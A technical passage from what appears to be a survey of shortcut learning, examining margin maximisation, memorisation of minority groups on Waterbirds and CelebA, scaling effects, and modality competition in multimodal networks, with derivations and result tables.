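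Puli and colleagues showed that noise can change this. Their d-dimensional inputs consist of the same two features and d − 2 coordinates of independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with d = 300, B = 10 and ρ = 0.9, then tested it with ρ = 0.1. After 50,000 epochs, it classified every training example correctly with a loss of about 10⁻⁹, but its test accuracy was below 40%. It was right on about 90% of the test examples that fit the shortcut and about 30% of those that did not.

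A short calculation shows how the largest-margin classifier can prefer the shortcut. A weight of 1 on the core feature gives every example a margin of 1. A weight of only 1/B on the shortcut does the same for the majority, but it pushes the k minority examples towards the wrong label. The classifier can correct them by memorising their noise. Its noise weights are then a small multiple of the sum of the minority examples' signed noise, meaning each example's noise multiplied by its label. This sum's inner product with each minority example's signed noise is about d, whereas with a majority example's it is only about √(kd) in size, with a random sign. If d is much larger than k, the correction therefore hardly disturbs the majority.

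Suppose the shortcut supplies a share a of the majority's margin and the core feature supplies 1 − a. The noise must then add 2a to each minority margin. If we ignore the chance overlaps, the squared length of the weights is

(1 − a)² + a²/B² + 4a²k/d

This is smallest when a = 1/(1 + 1/B² + 4k/d). With B = 10, d = 300 and k = 3 exceptions, a is about 0.95, so the classifier uses the shortcut for the majority and noise for the exceptions.

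Puli and colleagues prove that, with n examples, the shortcut contributes more than the core feature if the minority is less than a tenth of the data, d exceeds a constant times k log(3n), and B exceeds a constant times √(d/k). Accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than examples.

Their experiment, however, had about 100 exceptions rather than three. With k = 100, the formula gives 0.43 for the shortcut and 0.57 for the core feature, and it ignores chance overlaps, which make memorisation even harder. The theorem would cover this case only if its first constant were below 0.4, but the bounds in the proof require it to be much larger. The limiting margin alone therefore does not seem to explain a test accuracy below 40%. Incomplete convergence or the choice of optimiser may have contributed.

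### Losses that equalise the margins

Puli and colleagues prove that if d is smaller than the number of examples, a classifier with equal margins on all training examples must use the core feature alone. Using the core feature alone satisfies every equal-margin equation, and because there are more equations than weights, there is almost surely no other solution.

They tested four losses that stop rewarding large margins:

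- The damped loss multiplies the logit by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows. For a chosen scale T, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.28T.
- The mirrored loss follows logistic loss up to a chosen margin and rises symmetrically beyond it.
- The logarithmic penalty adds λ log(1 + s²) to logistic loss, where s is the logit.
- The squared penalty adds λs², which is spectral decoupling.

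On the linear task, the damped loss raised test accuracy to nearly 100%, and the other three also beat ordinary training. The squared penalty was introduced with a 2021 theory, but its success here supports the margin account over that theory, because Puli and colleagues show that the task violates an assumption of the theory's result on imperfect shortcuts.

They also trained networks on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are a shortcut for toxicity. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs, when they chose the settings without group labels:

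| Loss | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Damped | 70.8% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Mirrored | 76.7% | 74.5% | 66.0% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 74.2% | 77.9% | 66.8% |
| Squared penalty | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

These gains remove one doubt about the earlier tests of spectral decoupling, which used group information to choose the settings, but they are still only indirect evidence for the margin account. The networks had more weights than examples, so equal margins no longer imply that a network relies on the core feature. The losses also had separate settings for each class, which may have corrected for class imbalance.

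Whitening tests the role of scale more directly. Holstege and colleagues show that, after whitening, the largest-margin classifier is the one that minimises the sum of squared margins while giving every example a margin of at least 1. They analyse nearly the same synthetic task, with slight noise in both features and more noise coordinates than examples. For ρ = 0.9 and a noise variance of 0.01 in each feature, their formula gives a contribution of 0.97 from the core feature and 0.02 from the shortcut, regardless of the shortcut's scale B.

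Equalising margins helps less when no feature can make them equal. Lim and colleagues prove that, as the squared penalty becomes very strong, a linear network weights its features in the same proportions as it would under squared error. In their noisy clusters, those proportions still favour the shortcut, so they conclude that the preference for large margins is not the only cause of shortcut learning.

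### Two kinds of skew

Nagarajan and colleagues describe a more general condition under which the largest-margin classifier uses a shortcut. Consider the shortest weight vector that gives the whole training set a margin of 1 without using the shortcut, and the shortest one that does so for the minority alone. Let r be the length of the second divided by the length of the first. For a shortcut of size 1, an informal version of their theorem puts its weight between

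1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1

The weight is at least 0.6 if r = 0.04 and at most 0.11 if r = 0.9. They call a small r a geometric skew. On features computed from MNIST digits, they found that fitting more examples requires a longer weight vector, so a small minority needs a much shorter vector than the whole set. A classifier can then keep its weight vector shorter by using the shortcut for the majority and fitting the minority separately. In the data of Puli and colleagues, fitting three exceptions takes a vector of length about 0.1, compared with 1 for the whole training set.

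A positive shortcut weight does not always cause errors. When the shortcut flips, the margin falls by twice the shortcut's weight, so an example with a margin of 1 is still classified correctly if that weight is below 0.5. Puli and colleagues give a case in which the shortcut has positive weight but test accuracy is 100%.

The second mechanism, statistical skew, works even when the largest-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, because training stops before reaching that classifier. Under logistic or exponential loss, an imperfect shortcut's weight levels off while the core feature's weight keeps growing like log t, so the ratio of the shortcut's weight to the core weight declines only like 1/log t. On the noise-free data with B = 1, exponential loss and zero starting weights, this ratio falls to a tenth after about 100,000 units of time for ρ = 0.9 and after about 48 billion for ρ = 0.99.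 Nagarajan and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds with the same dependence on time for a wider class of data. The shrinking residual also slows the growth of the core weight, which preserves the shortcut's early lead.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, they made two copies of each image, one with a shortcut that matched the label and one with a shortcut that opposed it. They duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the opposing ones 10 to 1. Duplication adds no new points, so it cannot change the largest-margin classifier. Yet a fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both relied more on the shortcut after training on the duplicated data.

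### Two ways to measure a margin

In the slab experiments by Shah and colleagues, networks ignored features that would have moved the boundary further from the data. This is consistent with the margin account, because training favours a large logit margin relative to the size of the weights, not a large distance between the data and the boundary in input space.

The normalised margin and the input margin agree for a linear classifier but can differ for a network with hidden units. In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) calculate the normalised margin by dividing the smallest logit margin by the squared length of all the weights in both layers. It depends on how large a logit the weights can produce for their size, whereas the input margin depends on how far an example must move to change the prediction.

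A small example shows how they can conflict. Let x₁ = 0.9y, and let x₂ and x₃ each be ±1 with x₂x₃ = y, so the second feature is an exclusive-or. The table compares three two-layer ReLU networks without bias terms, each scaled to give every example a logit margin of 1.

| Features used | Distance to the boundary in input space | Squared length of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear feature | 0.90 | 4.44 |
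| Exclusive-or | 1.00 | 5.66 |
| Both | 1.35 | 5.11 |

The network that uses both features has the largest input margin, but the one that uses only x₁ has the smallest weight norm and so the largest normalised margin. A hidden unit that responds to x₁ can help classify every example in a class, while a unit for the exclusive-or helps with only half of them. No network of this type has a larger normalised margin than the linear one if x₁ has a size of at least 0.82. Below that size, using the exclusive-or increases the normalised margin.

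Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove that the two margins can differ greatly. They study two-layer ReLU networks trained on d-dimensional inputs that have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. Some such network classifies every training example correctly and changes its prediction only if the input moves a distance of order √d. But with about d examples, the networks that gradient descent approaches change their predictions when the input moves a distance that doesn't grow with d, and the same vector, added or subtracted, changes the prediction on every training example.

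In other cases the two margins nearly agree. *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2022) studies networks of leaky ReLU units, which scale down negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. When the training examples are nearly perpendicular to each other, which for n Gaussian examples requires roughly n² coordinates, training maximises the normalised margin exactly and produces a straight boundary. With equal numbers of positive and negative units and a leak of 0.1, that boundary's input margin is at least 55% of the largest possible for a straight boundary.

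In this setting, all the training examples end with the same logit margin, but the classifier can still use a shortcut. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks* (2023) shows that the boundary is nearly a uniform average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. If the average were exactly uniform, a shortcut that is as strong as the core feature and agrees with 90% of the labels would get 80% of the core feature's weight. Equal margins therefore rule out shortcuts only under further conditions, such as having more examples than coordinates.

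The normalised margin does not fully determine what a ReLU network learns, because the general theorem guarantees only that training approaches a stationary point of the margin problem. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) gives a two-layer example in which changing only the first layer would increase the margin that training reaches. Lyu and colleagues prove that a leaky ReLU network with small initial weights does reach the largest normalised margin, with a straight boundary, if the data are linearly separable and every input x has a counterpart −x with the opposite label.

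They also show that this result is fragile. Adding three suitable examples to any linearly separable dataset makes the network learn a straight boundary, although a bent one would have a larger normalised margin. One of the added examples lies far from the boundary and helps align the hidden units early in training, and the units never separate enough to form the bend. The optimiser also matters. For two-layer ReLU networks on Gaussian clusters, *The Rich and the Simple* finds that gradient descent learns a straight boundary with a suboptimal margin, while Adam learns a curved one closer to the best possible classifier.

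## Waterbirds and CelebA: when larger networks memorise the minority

In the noisy linear task of Puli and colleagues, a classifier could use a shortcut and memorise the exceptions even though the core feature predicted the label perfectly. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied a similar trade-off in image classifiers, where the core feature is noisy and a larger network has more capacity to memorise.

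In Waterbirds, the network must tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the birds have been pasted onto new backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, placing 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are the smallest group.

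For CelebA, the 2020 paper trained ResNet-10, a ten-layer image network, at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, it passed each image through a fixed, pretrained network, computed between 1 and 10,000 random ReLU features from the output, and fitted a logistic regression to those features. A larger Waterbirds model therefore had more features, but they were computed from the same representation of the image.

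The training objective divided each example's loss by its group's share of the data, so all four groups counted equally. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land therefore counted about 62 times as much as one landbird on land. The table gives the test error on the worst group.

| Task and training | Best small model | Models that fit the training data exactly |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, groups weighted equally | 25.6% | Above 60% |
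| Waterbirds, groups weighted equally | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| CelebA, ordinary training | Above 50% | Above 50% |
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | About 44% | About 44% |

The best small models were a network of width 1 and a classifier with 90 random features. Neither fitted its training data; their errors on the worst training group were 12.4% and 17.7%. Average test error fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen a large model.

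The large models lost the benefit of the weighting, but their size did not create the reliance on the shortcut, because ordinary training produced poor results at every size. The same thing happened with group DRO in the 2019 paper. A 50-layer network that fitted all of CelebA reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% with or without group DRO, because no group had any training loss left for the method to concentrate on. Weight decay strong enough to prevent an exact fit raised the figure to 86.7% with group DRO, but lowered it to 37.8% with ordinary training.

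### What it costs to memorise an example

To explain the result, Sagawa and colleagues analyse a linear classifier with three kinds of input. The core feature is the label y plus noise. The shortcut feature is a value of ±1, which matches y with probability ρ, plus a smaller amount of noise. The remaining N coordinates are pure noise, with a squared length of about σ² per example.

As in Puli and colleagues' task, the classifier can memorise an example by adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to its weights. When N is very large, the noise vectors are almost perpendicular to one another, so this hardly changes the classifier's output on any other example, whether or not it is in the training set.

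Training again approaches the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Suppose the two features, with weights w_c and w_s, give example i a margin of fᵢ. If fᵢ is below 1, the noise weights must supply the rest, which adds (1 − fᵢ)²/σ² to their squared length. If we treat the noise vectors as exactly perpendicular, the squared length of the whole vector is

w_c² + w_s² + (1/σ²) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − fᵢ)²

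With many examples, the sum matters most. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, including 50 exceptions, with a noise-free shortcut and core noise that has a standard deviation of 1.

| Features used | Examples memorised | Value of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, weight 1 | 50 | 200 |
| Core feature, weight 1 | about 500 | 500 |
| Core feature, weight 0.68 | about 680 | 460 |
| Core feature, weight 3 | about 250 | 1,370 |

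The shortcut gives each exception a margin of −1, so the noise must supply 2, which adds 4 to the squared norm of the weights. The core feature doesn't divide the examples as cleanly. At weight 1, half of them fall short of a margin of 1. A larger weight brings most of these up to the margin, but it pushes the 160 or so whose core value has the wrong sign further below it, so those must be memorised at any weight. The proof by Sagawa and colleagues uses the same comparison: the norm needed with the shortcut grows with the number of exceptions, while the norm needed with the core feature grows with the size of the whole training set.

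They summarise this as a bias towards memorising as few examples as possible, which is not quite exact. A core weight of 0.68 gives a lower value of the objective than a weight of 3, even though it leaves more examples to memorise, because the objective depends on the squared shortfalls rather than their number.

The shortest vector overall uses both features. Minimising the sum over both weights gives these error rates on new exceptions:

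| ρ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the minority | 16% | 39% | 58% | 79% | over 99% |

A classifier that used only the core feature would be wrong 16% of the time at any ρ. The noise in the core feature matters just as much, since halving it lowers the error at ρ = 0.95 from 79% to about 10%.

The calculation agrees fairly well with a simulation in the 2020 paper, which used 3,000 examples, ρ = 0.9 and random ReLU features. Each feature was spread over 100 coordinates, whose average had noise of 1 for the core feature and 0.1 for the shortcut. Worst-group error levelled off at about 55% in large models, while the best small model reached 28.5%. Larger models no longer did worse when the groups were balanced, when the core feature was less noisy than the shortcut, or when the shortcut carried no signal.

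The formal theorem requires far more extreme conditions. It guarantees a worst-group error of at least two thirds only when there are at least 100 exceptions and at least 2,000 majority examples for each one, or more than 200,000 examples in all. At that ratio, a classifier trained without the noise coordinates and with equal group weights has a worst-group error below a quarter.

### Weighting examples or discarding them

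Sagawa and colleagues also tried cutting every group down to the size of the smallest, instead of weighting the groups. This left 3.4% of the CelebA images and 4.6% of the Waterbirds images. Larger models now did better than smaller ones on the worst group as well as on average. On CelebA, a large network trained on the reduced set had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the small network trained on the full set with weights.

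The cost formula explains the difference. Once the model can fit every example, reweighting has no effect, because each example needs a margin of at least 1 whether it counts once or 62 times. Discarding an example removes that requirement. If we keep the 50 exceptions in the example above and only 50 of the other 950, the cost of the shortcut at weight 1 is still 200, but the cost of the core feature falls from about 460 to 46.

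This contrast also separates memorisation from gradient starvation. When all four groups count equally, the shortcut agrees with the label exactly half the time. It cannot lower the loss by itself, so it has no early lead that could starve the core feature, yet the large models still used it. On Waterbirds, the authors ran a standard solver to convergence on a convex problem, where the solution does not depend on which feature the classifier learns first. The classifier neglects the core feature there because memorising the exceptions takes less norm, not because the core feature's gradient has vanished. The argument is weaker for CelebA, where a real network trained for 50 epochs and both effects could have contributed.

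Discarding data helps only if it keeps the minority examples. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced the two classes by discarding examples from the larger one, without using group labels. On CelebA, they dropped dark-haired people, who are split almost evenly between men and women, so blond men became a larger share of the data and worst-group accuracy rose. On Waterbirds, they dropped more than two thirds of the landbirds, including birds from the minority group photographed on water, and worst-group accuracy fell. Giving the smaller class more weight, or sampling it more often, worked early in training on CelebA, but worst-group accuracy later collapsed. LaBonte and colleagues believe the networks overfitted the few minority examples they were trained on so often, though the team did not test this directly.

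A smaller training set can help for other reasons too. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, chose 10% of the Waterbirds images without group labels and raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by 11.33%. Their method trains one network to exaggerate the easy feature and a second on what the first leaves unexplained, then selects images by their losses in both. They justify the method by showing that, in a 50-layer network, the logit from the background alone settled much sooner than the logit from the bird alone. Success with a balanced subset fits several theories, because balancing also makes the shortcut useless as a predictor, so the failure of weighting in large models is more informative.

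### Larger pretrained networks

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied how network size affects worst-group performance under ordinary training when the groups are unknown. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of the language model BERT, and trained each to convergence. Larger networks were never clearly worse on the worst group. When training started from random weights, size made little difference. When it started from pretrained weights, larger networks did better on Waterbirds and on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, but not on CelebA. On Waterbirds, going from 18 to 152 layers cut the worst-group error by about 18%.

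These results limit the conclusion that a larger network is worse for the minority, though they are consistent with the 2020 experiments, which also found no harm from size in ordinary training. In the 2020 Waterbirds experiment, extra size could only add room to memorise, since the pretrained features were fixed. A deeper pretrained network may also represent the bird more accurately, which in the linear model means less noise in the core feature and fewer examples to memorise. Pham and colleagues did not measure this, so this explanation of why pretraining changed the trend remains a guess.

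LaBonte and colleagues then combined pretraining with class balancing, using networks of 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. When the balancing method suited the dataset, increasing network size raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12 percentage points, even among networks that fitted all their training data. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as size increased. They argue that Pham and colleagues, who did not balance the classes, were if anything too pessimistic about the effect of increasing network size.

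### A penalty that nobody added

The 2020 theory assumes that the shortcut is less noisy than the core feature, but Sagawa and colleagues point out that this need not hold. Bombari and Mondelli drop the assumption in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025). In their linear regression, half of each input is the core feature and the other half is the shortcut. The target depends only on the core half, plus noise. To measure reliance on the shortcut, they replace the core half with an independent one and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original target.

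Without a penalty, and with more examples than input coordinates, this covariance is zero on average. Least squares recovers the true weights, apart from an error due to the noise in the targets, and the true weights ignore the shortcut. Weight decay changes that. Suppose every core coordinate has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with its own shortcut coordinate, also of variance 1. Their formula for the covariance then reduces to

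0.81τ/((1 + τ)² − 0.81)

where τ is an effective penalty that increases with λ. The covariance is 0 at τ = 0, 0.20 at τ = 0.1 and 0.25 at τ = 1, then falls to 0.07 at τ = 10, where the penalty shrinks the whole output. Moderate weight decay spreads the weight over correlated inputs, and a shortcut gains more from this if its variance is concentrated in a few strong directions. Bombari and Mondelli use the largest of these variances as their measure of simplicity. On photographs of boats and trucks, evening out the variance of the background reduced the model's reliance on it.

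Under their conditions, the best λ for ordinary test data lies in the range where reliance on the shortcut is still rising. Tuning λ on such data therefore favours some use of the shortcut, which helps predict the target as long as the correlation lasts.

Their result on size concerns a very wide network with a fixed random hidden layer. They prove that it makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a positive penalty, even if λ = 0. The nonlinear part of the hidden layer adds almost the same constant to each example's inner product with itself and almost nothing to its inner products with others. In effect, each example gets a private direction, just as the noise coordinates provide in the 2020 model, and fitting an example through that direction costs norm. For λ = 0, the hidden penalty is

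(input coordinates / training examples) × r

where r measures how nonlinear the hidden units are. It is about 0.1 for tanh units. In a simulation with 800 coordinates and 2,000 examples, a tanh network relied on the shortcut without any weight decay, while a network of nearly linear units, with r about 0.01, hardly did. The width does not appear in the formula, so once the network is wide enough, widening it further should change nothing.

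This analysis covers squared error and an untrained hidden layer. A two-layer ReLU network trained in the usual way also clearly relied on the shortcut at λ close to 0, on coloured digits and on the boats and trucks. For linear regression with a strong signal, *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) likewise found that accuracy on the minority worsens as the model grows beyond what the data require.

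### Size in vision-language models

People now often classify images with models trained on captioned pictures from the web, which compare an image with short text descriptions of the classes. These models never train on the CelebA labels, so they cannot memorise the labels of the blond men. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 such models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. In the sets of models they matched to isolate the effect of size, the worst-group error on CelebA was between 12% and 21%, far below the 60% for the large networks of 2020.

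Larger models tended to do better on CelebA, with a rank correlation of 0.48 between size and worst-group accuracy. Much of that correlation seems to come from other differences between the models. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that shared their design, training data and image resolution, the larger one was on average 0.56 percentage points worse on CelebA but 2.63 points better on ImageNet.

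UrbanCars is harder because the background and a second object both act as shortcuts for the type of car. There the rank correlation was 0.05, and the matched comparisons gave an average loss of 4.22 points. Individual results varied widely, with 12 gains and 13 losses. In one family, moving to the next size up cut worst-group accuracy from 82.4% to 34.4%. Size helped most on images where both shortcuts agreed with the car and least where both disagreed, which suggests that larger models make better use of context whether or not it is reliable.

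The training data predicted robustness more consistently than model size did. The amount of data had a rank correlation of 0.57 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars. Among models trained on roughly two billion images, those trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on the worst group of UrbanCars, while those trained on an unfiltered collection averaged 54.1%.

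The evidence is also mixed for models that answer questions about images. *Chimera* (2025) found that larger models depend slightly less on cues in the wording of the question, though this shortcut remains a serious problem. *To See or To Please* (2026) found that a larger model of the same generation was no better grounded in the image. However, a change in post-training, the tuning after the main training run, could restore a model's ability to decline questions it could not answer from the image.

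## Audio and video trained together: one input type crowds out another

Giving a network more information can make it less accurate. In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) trained networks on Kinetics, a collection of about 260,000 video clips showing 400 kinds of human action. A network that received only the video frames classified 72.6% of the validation clips correctly. Adding the soundtrack lowered accuracy to 71.4%, and adding optical flow (a record of how each part of the picture moves) as well lowered it to 70.0%.

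These networks used late fusion, in which each type of input, or modality, had its own branch of layers and a small classifier combined the branches' outputs. The joint network could have matched the frames-only network by giving the audio features zero weight, but training did not reach that solution.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to overfitting. The joint network was more accurate than the frames-only network on the training clips but less accurate on new ones, and audio overfitted the most. Their remedy gives each branch its own classifier and loss, and weights each loss by how well that branch's progress carries over to held-out data. This raised accuracy to 75.8%. But a separate loss also leaves each branch with an error that the other branch cannot reduce, so accuracy should also rise if gradient starvation were the cause.

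### What each branch learned

Du, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*, fitted a linear probe to each branch after joint training and compared its accuracy with that for a branch of the same design trained alone. The VGG-Sound dataset covers 309 kinds of sound, and the UCF101 dataset covers 101 kinds of action.

| Dataset and branch | Trained jointly | Trained alone |
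|---|---|---|
| VGG-Sound, audio | 43.4% | 45.2% |
| VGG-Sound, video frames | 15.6% | 23.2% |
| UCF101, video frames | 75.7% | 77.1% |
| UCF101, optical flow | 48.1% | 75.0% |

On UCF101, frames and optical flow perform almost equally well when trained alone, but in joint training optical flow lost 27 percentage points and the frames lost about one. Du and colleagues call this insufficient learning "modality laziness".

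Joint training does not always make the whole network worse than its best branch. On VGG-Sound, the joint network scored 49.5%, compared with 45.2% for audio alone, even though both of its branches were worse than separately trained ones. *Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier* (2026) warns that good joint performance can hide weak branches. None of the earlier studies of branch use it reviewed compared a trained branch with an untrained one that had the same starting weights. The most extreme result on UCF101 was 7.7% for optical flow in a network with attention-based fusion. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the optical-flow branch had learned anything.

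Another experiment on UCF101 shows that one input type can crowd out another even when the hidden layers are not trained together. Du and colleagues trained the branches separately, froze them, and then trained one linear classifier on both sets of features. The part of this classifier that reads optical flow scored only 52.9% when used alone, and the part that reads the frames scored 68.2%. The shared classifier had made poor use of the features, although all of them were still available. It scored 84.4% as a whole, while averaging the predictions of the two separate networks gave 86.8%.

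Their theorem treats training as picking features from a list, most predictive first, until the training error reaches zero. Suppose audio alone needs 10 features to fit the training set and video alone needs 14. Joint training can pick from both lists, so it needs at most 10, and each modality ends up with fewer features than it would have learned alone. The theorem assumes the order of learning and the stopping point, so it describes what suppression leads to better than it explains why suppression happens.

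### A race from random starting weights

*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) derives the order of learning from gradient descent. The data have K classes and two modalities. In each modality, every class has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and an example is a sparse combination of these directions plus noise. Usually the correct class's direction has the largest coefficient. In a small fraction of examples, which the paper terms insufficient, that coefficient is so small that other classes' directions obscure it.

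Each modality has one hidden layer, with m units for each class. The network adds up the units' outputs to get the class's logit, so the branches affect each other only through the output error. The activation is a smoothed ReLU that behaves like x^q near zero, with q at least 3. Let Γ be the largest response of any of a class's units to that class's direction. Early in training it grows approximately as

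Γ′ = A Γ^(q−1)

where A depends on the strength of the signal. This is the explosive growth that Deng and colleagues found with cubic units. Suppose q = 3, A is the same for both modalities, and the random starting values are 0.010 for audio and 0.008 for video. When the audio response reaches 1, the video response has reached only about 0.04.

A stronger signal also helps a modality win. The winner is the modality with the larger starting value of Γ × d^(1/(q−2)), where d is proportional to the average q-th power of the class's coefficient in that modality, with the same constant for both modalities. If q = 3 and the audio coefficients are twice as large as the video coefficients, video wins only if its starting response is more than eight times as large as audio's. The paper proves that even a much weaker modality wins with probability at least m^(−O(1)), which shrinks no faster than a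 power of m, the number of units per class.

Up to this point, the losing modality has only fallen behind. Once the winner lowers the loss, the loser's response stays near its starting value until training has almost converged. A companion theorem shows that the network would have learned either modality well alone, so the winner's presence causes the neglect. In the slab and exclusive-or data, a strong feature also determined which examples a hidden unit responded to. Here each modality has its own branch, so the winner can't affect the loser's hidden units in this way. This makes it a cleaner case of gradient starvation than most of the single-input results.

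The two modalities compete separately for each class, so a network could learn some classes from audio and others from video. Its test error is roughly the average of the single-modality errors, weighted by how often each modality wins. If the error rate is 2% for audio alone and 6% for video alone, and audio wins 70% of the time, the joint network's error rate is about 3.2%. If insufficient examples occurred independently in the two modalities, a network that used both well could have an error rate of about 0.1%.

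Huang and colleagues found similar gaps in a network that classified products from images and text. For some classes that an image-only network sometimes recognised, the jointly trained image branch scored zero. Their theorem is weaker than their description of it. It guarantees that the neglected branch errs on at least 1/K of examples, where K is the number of classes. They compare this to random guessing, which would err on all but 1/K of examples. The theorem also requires an enormous number of classes. With the exponents given in the paper, the correct coefficient in an insufficient example scales as K^(−0.05) and the competing ones as one over a power of log K. Even if that power is 1, the correct coefficient becomes smaller than the competing ones only when K exceeds about 10³⁹.

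### How long one modality is used alone

Linear networks give the length of the delay. Extend the solution for a single input to two modalities, x_A and x_B, each with its own two-layer branch, and add the branches' outputs. With squared error and balanced weights, the products of the two layers' weights, u_A and u_B, follow

u_A′ = 2u_A(s_A − v_A u_A − c u_B)

u_B′ = 2u_B(s_B − v_B u_B − c u_A)

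Here s is a modality's average product with the target, v is its variance, and c is the average product of the two modalities. As with a single input, the stronger signal grows faster. If s_A is larger, u_A levels off first, at s_A/v_A, after a time t_A of about ln(1/u₀)/(2s_A). By then u_B has grown only to about u₀^(1 − s_B/s_A), and its growth rate has changed from 2s_B to 2(s_B − c s_A/v_A). The bracket measures what x_B can still explain after x_A has explained all it can. The time t_B at which the network learns x_B therefore satisfies

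t_B/t_A ≈ 1 + (s_A − s_B)/(s_B − c s_A/v_A)

The period between t_A and t_B, when the network uses only x_A, is longer if the strengths are more unequal or if x_B adds little to x_A.

For example, let the target be x_A + x_B, where x_A and x_B have standard deviations of 2 and 1, and let the products start at 0.001. The table gives the time when the weight on x_B reaches half its final size of 1. In early fusion, both inputs feed a single hidden layer, so they share its outgoing weights. The last column gives the time for a network that receives only x_B.

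| Correlation between x_A and x_B | Late fusion | Early fusion | x_B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

With late fusion, the weight on x_A reaches 0.5 before time 0.9 in every row. When the modalities are uncorrelated, the network learns x_B late, as it would a weak mode in a single-input network, but x_A does not suppress it. At a correlation of 0.9, x_A delays the learning of x_B by a factor of more than eight. Early fusion removes this delay because x_A enlarges the outgoing weights that x_B also uses. The weight on x_B still takes much longer to approach its full size.

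In deeper networks, the delay between learning x_A and learning x_B depends on where the branches meet. A three-layer network with uncorrelated modalities and individual weights that start at 0.01 learns x_A at about time 24 or 25 wherever the branches meet. It learns x_B less than one unit of time later if they meet in the first layer, at about time 27 if they meet in the second, and at about time 99 if they meet only at the output. Learning x_A enlarges the weights in any shared layer, which also increases the gradient for x_B. If the branches meet only at the output, every weight in the x_B branch is still tiny after the network has learned x_A.

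If x_B explains nothing that x_A does not, the denominator in the formula is zero and the delay is permanent. For example, when the inputs are 3y and y, the weaker input contributes 10% of the output in a network with a shared hidden layer, but only 0.7% in one with separate branches whose weights start at 0.001. Smaller starting weights reduce its share further.

Neglect can also become permanent when the network has more weights than training examples. If the network uses one modality alone for long enough, that modality's branch can fit every example, including the noise. No error then remains to train the other branch, even if its modality would improve predictions on new data.

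The modality that the network learns first may be the less useful one. How soon it learns a modality depends on s, but how much that modality alone can lower the loss depends on s²/v. If the target is x_A + 6x_B, and the inputs are independent with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, then s is 4 for x_A and 1.5 for x_B. The network learns x_A first, although x_B can lower the loss more than twice as much. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) demonstrates this "superficial modality preference" in a toy task.

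### Chance or a faster signal

As with two features of one input, the same residual multiplies the gradients of both branches. But each branch grows from its own random weights and shares no hidden units with the other. How much these initial weights affect the outcome depends on how unequal the signals are. In the linear model with two-layer branches and equally strong, fully redundant modalities, a branch that starts twice as large as the other ends up contributing twice as much to the output. With the activation function used by Huang and colleagues, a much smaller initial difference is enough for the network to neglect one modality almost entirely.

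Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) give evidence on both causes in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning in Multi-modal Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to recognise hand gestures from colour and depth video. The network had a branch for each type of video, and fusion modules passed information between the branches at several layers. Cutting off the information from depth lowered the colour branch's accuracy by 63%, while cutting off the information from colour lowered the depth branch's accuracy by 1%. They propose that a network relies on the type of input it learns from fastest.

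When both branches received the same input, the imbalance was distributed symmetrically around zero over repeated runs, as expected if the favoured branch were random. With two different inputs, the distribution was no longer symmetric. So the random weights can determine which branch is favoured when the signals are equal, but when the signals differ, the data usually make one branch more likely to be favoured.

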